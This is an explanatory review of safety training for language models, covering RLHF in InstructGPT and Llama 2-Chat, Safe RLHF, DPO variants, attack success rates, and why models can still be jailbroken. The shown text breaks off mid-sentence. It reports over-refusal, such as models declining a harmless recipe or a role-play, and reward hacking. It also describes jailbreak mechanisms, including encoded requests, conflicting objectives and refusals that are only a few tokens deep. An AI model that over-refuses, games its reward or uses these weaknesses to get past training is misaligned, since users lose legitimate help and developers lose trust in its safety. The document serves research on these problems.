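# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and layer-wise model editing as safety training for language models

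## What safety training is and how its strength is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece at a time, using arithmetic on billions of stored numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers. Safety training is any change to the weights meant to make the model decline a harmful request or answer it safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes weights across the whole model to push it towards answers that human raters prefer. Layer-wise model editing changes weights only in a few chosen places. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and add a runtime filter, which separately checks the model's inputs and outputs.

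Researchers usually measure the strength of safety training by the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. That share varies a good deal with the attacker, the test settings and the judge, which makes it hard to establish how well the training works.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads text as *tokens*: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. It turns every token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings into a token's vector information from the tokens before it, so that "bank" acquires a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. The vector that a layer passes on to the next layer for a given token is that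 token's *hidden state*. In most current models a layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the final token to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. It then runs the computation again, once for each token in the answer.

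A model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other text, by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens. After a request for help with a burglary, it might give a probability of 0.9 to a first token that begins an apology and 0.05 to one that begins a list of instructions. The model's weights determine these probabilities, without any list of forbidden topics, and safety training works by shifting those probabilities.

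### From pretrained model to assistant

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this process unusually fully in *Olmo 3*, releasing their data and the intermediate versions of their models along with the final ones. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add four more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

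Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the base model behave more like an assistant. The developers collect prompts together with good answers and train on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which makes each token of the answer more probable given everything before it. Preference training follows, using comparisons between two or more answers to the same prompt to move the model towards the better answer. RLHF does this through a separate scoring model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly.

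Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the sequence familiar with the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the comparisons, far less data than a pretraining corpus contains. Their human labellers still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The later stages are also short. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues put pretraining and its extensions at about 47 days and everything afterwards at about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

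Ouyang and colleagues attribute base models' failure to decline harmful requests reliably to their training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely", and it favours a refusal only when the page would probably contain one. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests, against 90% for chat models, while both kinds refused 3% of harmless ones. These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a tendency to refuse that already exists after pretraining but is far too weak to rely on.

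The clearest stage-by-stage measurements come from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), which tested successive versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the first set and 35.4% of the second. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates for the Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, were 3.0% and 4.8%. The DPO stage then raised both rates, and the finished model gave unsafe answers to 3.9% and 9.8%. Olmo's preference data target general quality, so the rise is weak evidence about preference training that aims at safety, but it shows that a later stage can undo part of what an earlier one achieved. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model had even more varied effects on SORRY-Bench.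 A version trained on general tasks reached 55.7%, well above the base model, and one trained to follow precise instructions fell to 10.3%.

Instruction tuning and safety training are different, even when a single training stage does both. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a model tuned to follow instructions, complied with roughly 70% of the clearly harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Its training procedure is not public, so outsiders cannot determine why.

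Safety training can also begin during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model completed unsafe prompts in 44% of tests, compared with 11% for a base model with safety measures built into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) went further by adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining, and cut the rate from 9.89% to 1.01% before any fine-tuning. The two papers used different tests, so the gap between their standard base models should not be read as a difference in safety, even though it is larger in percentage points than the reduction from either intervention.

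### Where a safeguard can act

The path from a user's prompt to the reply looks like this:

prompt → input filter → first layer → … → last layer → answer → output filter → user

RLHF changes weights throughout the model's layers. Layer-wise editing changes the weights in particular layers, or trains against what those layers compute. A runtime filter checks the model's input, output or both, and leaves the layers unchanged. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls safeguards that alter the model "model-level" defences and those around it "system-level" defences.

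### Jailbreaks and attackers

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its training taught it to withhold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an attack made through the prompt by the system's own user and "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

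Researchers also sort attackers by how much they know about the system. An attacker with *white-box* access knows everything about it, including the model's design and weights. An attacker with *black-box* access can send prompts and read replies but knows little or nothing else, like an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot. Many cases fall between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make to learn how a defence holds up in the worst case, but it is the normal situation for a model with downloadable weights. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and a test that uses only prompts does not measure resistance to such retraining.

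An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as access to the weights. A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks, often a published collection of prompts, chosen without regard to the defence. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The distinction comes from older work on classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues recount that researchers in that field repeatedly published defences they had tested only against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke these defences. A black-box attacker can also be adaptive, because reading the paper that describes a defence does not require access to the weights.

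### What an attack success rate counts

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to xᵢ, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits that behaviour and 0 otherwise. For a whole benchmark, the researcher averages the result over behaviours.

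Papers in this area often use two collections of requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, across seven categories such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), includes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. An attack counts as successful if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction.

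Suppose a team sends a model 200 harmful requests and gets 30 harmful answers. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. Even at face value, this rate is imprecise. If the requests are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from about 11% to 21%. A rival defence that scores 12% on a test of the same size is therefore not clearly better.

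The judge also makes errors. Early studies often counted an answer as a success whenever it didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. Most researchers now use another language model or a trained classifier as the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, agreed with the humans on 92.3% of answers in the first set and wrongly called 5.8% of the unsuccessful attacks successful. HarmBench's classifier agreed on 88.3%. On the second set, which leaves out plain refusals and so keeps the harder cases, about a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge called successful were failures according to the human labels. In the example, if human readers would have found exactly 30 harmful answers, a judge that caught all 30 but had a false-positive rate of 5.8% would also flag about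 ten of the other 170, and the team would report a success rate of 20% instead of 15%.

Test settings also affect the measured rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that with older, word-matching judges, the answer length the tester allowed could shift the rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning off and then on, without changing the weights. The share of unsafe answers was higher with reasoning on at all four model sizes, in one case rising from 31.7% to 40.8%.

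The 15% does not measure how useful the answers are, either to an attacker or to ordinary users. The 30 harmful answers may be detailed and correct, or vague and wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human raters, partly because prompts that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. The 170 answers that the judge passed as safe may be sensible refusals, or they may be *degenerate output*, repetitive or meaningless text that a safety classifier may count as safe. A model that replied to every prompt with the same syllable could therefore score 0%, the best possible result.

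A model that refused everything would also have a low attack success rate. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. In *Beyond Safe Data*, a model called SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because this would be inappropriate. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. They had selected safe prompts that several leading models already refused, and newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors. Still, the correlation is strong enough that a fall in attack success means little without the same model's refusal rate on harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes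 that measured over-refusal also depends heavily on the benchmark, the judge and the setting in which people use the model.

Finally, the 15% covers only the attacks that the team tried. If the test used a fixed set of attacks, an attacker who adapts to the model might do far better against the same weights. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit. A result also holds only at the time of the test, because new attacks appear and developers keep training their models.

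## Reinforcement learning from human feedback in Llama 2-Chat

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. In RLHF, developers therefore collect comparisons between answers, fit a *reward model* that scores answers in line with those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic applied it to general-purpose assistants. Meta followed in July 2023 with Llama 2-Chat and described its safety training in unusual detail, so it is a good example of how the parts work together.

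### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, mainly to be useful. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion weights learned to predict their rankings. The team put helpfulness first during training, even for requests that might be harmful, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

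As one would expect from that choice, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it lost this advantage without the instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause real harm. Preference training had made the model more obedient to everyone, including people with harmful requests. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

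In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate training targets and collected a set of comparisons for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* answer. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets often favoured opposite answers. A reward model trained on both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and larger reward models did this better. Training with human feedback lowered small models' scores on standard tests of ability, but not those of the models with 13 and 52 billion weights.

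The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness returned when the team trained the assistant. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a model can score very well on harmlessness by learning to recognise and decline harmful requests, whereas being helpful takes many different skills. Their labelling made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked out the worse answer, so the data showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and they recommended asking crowdworkers to pick the best answer in future. Anthropic soon replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's own judgements, guided by written rules, in *Constitutional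 AI* (2022).

### Safety demonstrations and comparison data

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights. Meta released three of them but held back the 34-billion version because it had not had time for sufficient *red-teaming*, in which people search for prompts that produce unsafe answers.

The pipeline began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 demonstrations. For the safety demonstrations, annotators wrote prompts they expected to produce unsafe answers, then wrote safe and helpful replies. Meta's guidelines covered criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law. A good reply dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then offered further information if possible. The demonstrations therefore supplied examples of good replies to such prompts, which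 Anthropic's harmlessness data had lacked. Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

Annotators then wrote prompts and, for each one, chose between two answers from different versions of the model. They marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). In the safety task, they tried to elicit unsafe behaviour and chose the safer answer. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety together over 14 weekly batches.

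Annotators also labeled each answer in the safety comparisons as safe or unsafe. In 18% of the pairs the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Most of the safety data therefore consisted of comparisons between two safe or two unsafe answers, which differed only in degree.

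Meta collected the data in weekly batches because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and each round of training changes the chat model's answers. Before training each new version, Meta collected new comparisons using the latest one.

### Two reward models

To make a reward model, Meta copied the chat model and replaced the part that scores possible next tokens with one that outputs a single number. Training assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

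P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the answer that the annotator chose, y_r the answer that the annotator rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

where m is a margin that grows with how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer.

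If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one −0.4, the difference is 1.6. Without a margin, this gives a preference probability of 0.83 and a loss of 0.18. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the loss would have been 1.78, and training would have changed its weights much more. For pairs marked "significantly better", Meta tried margins of 1 and 3. These raise the loss in the example to 0.44 and 1.62, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even though their order is already right. On "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness data, the larger margin raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7%, and it hardly changed the average over all pairs.

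Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because combining them in a single score would have meant reconciling conflicting standards. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

The safety reward model picked the annotators' choice in 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the errors came from pairs that the annotators found hard to separate. Accuracy was 94.3% on pairs marked "significantly better" and 55.3% on those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Human labellers often disagree too; in the study by Ouyang and colleagues, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Meta also added a loss term that trained the safety model to classify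 answers as safe or unsafe as well as rank them. With this term, the share of unsafe answers that the model caught at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### The rule that decides which score counts

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer, and Meta obtained it with a switch instead of an average. With p for the prompt, g for the generated answer, R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, the rule is:

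R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p) if p carries a safety tag or R_s(g | p) < 0.15

R_c(g | p) = R_h(g | p) otherwise

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit an unsafe answer. The reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or if the safety score is below 0.15, which suggests a clearly unsafe answer. Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score. The Ponzi explanation would get a low reward of 0.21 if its prompt were tagged, but 0.98 if it were not, because its safety score is above the threshold.

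On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe answers. If a prompt had no tag, an unsafe answer above the threshold would have received its full helpfulness reward, so the method depended heavily on the tags.

Meta converted the chosen score from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unbounded one, then standardised it. This made training more stable and balanced the reward against the penalty described below.

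### Rejection sampling and policy optimisation

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, at first using only *rejection sampling*. The latest 70-billion-weight model generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. Meta then fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as if it were a demonstration. Generating more answers tends to widen the gap in score between the best one and the typical one, which gives the models more to learn from.

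Rejection sampling also made the third version, which was trained only on answers generated by the second, worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set.

After the fourth version, Meta added *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. PPO generates one answer per prompt, scores it, and makes its tokens more probable if the score was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. It limits the size of each update and then generates new answers with the updated model. Rejection sampling, by contrast, collects a whole dataset from one fixed version. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

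E[R̃_c(g | p)] − β D_KL(π(g | p) ‖ π₀(g | p))

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers generated by π, R̃_c is the standardised reward, and π₀ is the model as it was before this stage. The last term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(π(g | p)/π₀(g | p)) over answers generated by π, so it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Meta used 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

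If the new model makes each token of a 200-token answer 1.28 times as probable as before, the logarithms of these ratios add up to about 49 over the whole answer. At β = 0.01, the penalty is then about 0.5. Because the rewards are standardised, this cancels roughly half a standard deviation of reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy that trains against it for long enough may find answers that score highly but that people dislike, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Bai and colleagues looked for this by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting a reward model to each half, then training a policy against one model and checking its answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. They also found that,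 for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the policy's divergence from the original model.

Bai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Touvron and colleagues found it useful, but they also updated the reward model repeatedly and checked it against another one trained on public data. They saw no sign of reward hacking and thought the repeated updates might be why.

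PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps. At about 330 seconds per step, this took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model, compared with the months Meta spent on annotation and repeated fine-tuning.

### Context distillation

Meta's last safety technique, *context distillation*, relies on the model answering more safely when its prompt opens with an instruction to be responsible. The developers put such an instruction before an adversarial prompt, recorded the model's answer, and then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the same prompt without the instruction. Instructions that were tailored to the type of risk and outlined a good answer raised safety scores more than generic ones.

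The technique also increased refusals of harmless prompts, so Meta applied it only to adversarial ones. Even there, it could turn a good answer into a vague one full of generic warnings, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original. Meta also used this reward model to supply the reward for reinforcement learning and to evaluate the results in the experiments that follow.

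### What more safety data changed

Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of Llama 2 to find out how the amount of safety data affects a model. Each version used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. These runs followed the supervised fine-tuning recipe, so they test the effect of the data, not of PPO.

As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose markedly and the very low scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest that there were already enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. Meta's own reward models produced both scores, so the experiment shows that the chat models moved towards responses those reward models scored highly. This is weaker evidence than human ratings would have been.

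Over-refusal increased as well. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses to two sets of harmless prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one case to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing unsafe, refusals rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57. One asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model refused because it mistook this for a drug.

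Over-refusal was very rare in general use but common when harmless questions sounded dangerous. An average helpfulness score does not show this difference. In one example, the user asked the model to play someone with strong opinions about pizza and invited it out for a slice. When trained on half of the safety data, the model played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. When trained on all of it, the model declined, recommended respecting other people's tastes, and scored 0.04.

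### Safety violations in human tests

For the main safety evaluation, Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). An answer counted as a violation if a majority rated it 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, which included ChatGPT and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. Across the models, longer conversations produced more violations than single messages. Llama 2-Chat did worst on unqualified advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

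Touvron and colleagues warn that the test applied content standards which probably favoured their own model. Another difficulty is that short answers can avoid violations without being helpful. Falcon's answers were often only a sentence or two long, so they contained few violations, but many received a 3, meaning safe and unhelpful. Falcon was similar to the 34-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat on violations but much worse on average rating.

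On ToxiGen, an automatic test for hateful statements about minority groups, the 70-billion-weight model went from 24.60% toxic outputs before fine-tuning to 0.01% after it. ToxiGen does not involve an attacker who tries to get around the training, so a score near zero is weak evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

Red-teaming comes closer to that situation, because people can change their approach when one fails. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. At first, testers found an average of 1.8 prompts per hour that produced a violation in the 7-billion-weight model. After several rounds this fell to 0.45, which is still about one every two hours. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in the previous round, which Meta had used in training.

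### Safe RLHF: harm as a constraint

Meta used a fixed rule to switch between two scores, with a threshold and tags that its developers had chosen by hand. In *Safe RLHF*, published later in 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues proposed adjusting the balance during training. Their annotators ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model* C, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and harmless ones a score below zero.

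The goal is then to make answers as helpful as possible subject to a limit on harm:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the limit is. To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues combined the two parts using a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(y, x)] + λ(E[C(y, x)] + d)

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating λ. While answers are on average too harmful, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once they are within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness regains its influence.

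A detailed but harmful answer might have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, the harmful answer has a value of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the cautious one 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so training favours the harmful answer. If λ has risen to 3, their values are −1 and 3.5, and training favours the cautious answer. Fixing λ at 3 from the start might produce the over-cautious assistant that Anthropic had encountered, which letting λ change during training is meant to avoid.

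The limit applies only to the average cost, which is a weakness for safety. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a condition on every answer, which would be preferable, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. With d at zero, one answer with a cost of 4 is acceptable if four others each have a cost of −1, and an attacker looks for such exceptions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later variants, including one that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

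Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant that gave both harmless and harmful answers. They ran three rounds, adding red-teaming prompts from the second round on. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The moving multiplier also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighting of the two scores.

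### DPO: training without a reward model

Both Meta's pipeline and Safe RLHF need several large models at once and must keep generating new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid most of this. Their starting point is that the KL-penalised objective has a known solution. For a reward r and a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, the best possible policy is

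π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy takes the reference model's probabilities and increases those of answers with a high reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the results add up to 1, and in practice it is too expensive to compute. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

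L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

DPO's loss has the same form as the loss for Meta's reward models, without the margin. It replaces the reward model's score with the language model's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference model. DPO therefore removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the need to generate answers during training. It still needs preference pairs and a fixed reference model, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

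At the start of training the two models are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With a typical β of 0.1, the difference between the two logarithms has to grow to 16 for the loss to fall to 0.18, as in the earlier example. It would be enough for each token of a 200-token preferred answer to become only about 4% more probable, and each token of an equally long rejected answer about 4% less probable.

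Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those results made DPO attractive as a method that needs less compute, but they don't establish how well it works for safety. DPO's loss also depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. Other answers then become more probable, and these may be worse than either.

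### How the pipeline has changed since 2023

The Llama 2-Chat figures are 2023 results for models that are now far behind the best ones. They are useful as a record of how a complete safety pipeline behaved, but they do not show how often a current model refuses or fails. Open pipelines have also changed. The Olmo 3 models of 2025 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, with DPO used where Meta had used reward models.

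*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recent pipeline of this kind aimed at safety. It adds multilingual safety data to the training of Apertus-8B-Instruct, an open model, first through supervised fine-tuning and then through DPO on preference pairs built from the fine-tuned model's own answers. For harmless prompts, the preferred answer is helpful and the rejected one is an over-refusal, which the developers force if the model has not produced one by itself. Meta measured over-refusal after training, whereas this pipeline trains the model directly against it. Such training is still needed because, across the models tested, the same instruction tuning that lowered attack success also raised over-refusal.

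Results from DPO depend a good deal on the preference data and the starting model. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. Supervised fine-tuning made its refusals more fluent but left it refusing too many harmless prompts. DPO cut those refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test, but its fluency fell back to about the level of the untuned model. By contrast, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that small models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset about the overall quality of answers. The drop was smaller if the last part of their pretraining had included safety-related text. Olmo 3 also gave more unsafe answers after its DPO stage.

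The widest comparison comes from Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*. They gave eight open base models, including Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained them on safety preferences from the Peking University project behind Safe RLHF. They tested DPO, a variant called IPO that stops the gap between the preferred and rejected answers from growing without limit, and SafeDPO, which uses the safety labels to correct or discard pairs. DPO and SafeDPO reduced attack success the most, but they also made the models refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. IPO largely avoided these problems but made the models only slightly safer. When they examined Gemma 2 more closely, they found that both DPO and SafeDPO made even the preferred answers less probable, which the loss function allows.

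Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss, Suan, which separately keeps each answer's probability close to its probability under the reference model. Suan came close to DPO's attack success rates without DPO's extra refusals or loss of quality, although they tuned Suan's settings and ran the rival methods with published defaults. They also found that DPO with a very small β of 0.01 made Llama 3.1's output so degenerate that its attack success rate was no longer meaningful.

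These comparisons used fixed sets of harmful requests, so they measure how well preference training works against people who ask fairly directly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines how three kinds of post-training produce refusals inside a model, and warns against treating any of them as a reliable defence where security is critical.

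## Why preference-trained models can still be made to comply

A model can refuse almost every harmful request made directly and still answer the same requests in another form. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) showed this for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming. GPT-4 answered one of these when asked directly, and Claude answered none. For every request, at least one of the 28 jailbreaks tested worked on each model. On 317 further requests that both models refused when asked directly, at least one of the strongest jailbreaks worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

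These figures include any on-topic answer, correct or not, and both models are long out of date. The two explanations Wei and colleagues proposed have held up better.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. These objectives usually agree, but some jailbreaks make them conflict, so that a refusal would disobey a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. Wei and colleagues call this *competing objectives*. The RLHF formula already contains this conflict, because the reward for a refusal has to outweigh the KL penalty. InstructGPT's objective also included a term for predicting pretraining text.

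To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues wrote control versions of two jailbreaks that kept the format but removed the conflict. The first jailbreak had worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, and its control worked on 6%. The second had worked on 25%, and its control worked on none.

Their other explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that the safety data never included and answer it as it would any other. Greater ability can make this worse. When Wei and colleagues sent encoded requests, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to 3%, while GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%.

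More varied safety data should help with mismatched generalisation, at least for the forms of request that developers think of. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, probably because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role play. However, it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and other jailbreaks still worked. Competing objectives are harder to fix with data because the conflict lies in what training optimises. Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might have to build human values into pretraining. The researchers could confirm their explanations only indirectly because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published how it trained its models.

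### Safety in the first few tokens

Both explanations concern the prompt. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied which tokens of the answer safety training changes. Given 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

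When Qi and colleagues began the base Llama 2 model's answers with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned how to continue a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into a set of instructions. Safety training could therefore make a model do well on most tests just by making those opening words more likely.

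To find out whether it had done so, they collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions and ran the answers through the chat model and the base model one token at a time. At each position k they computed

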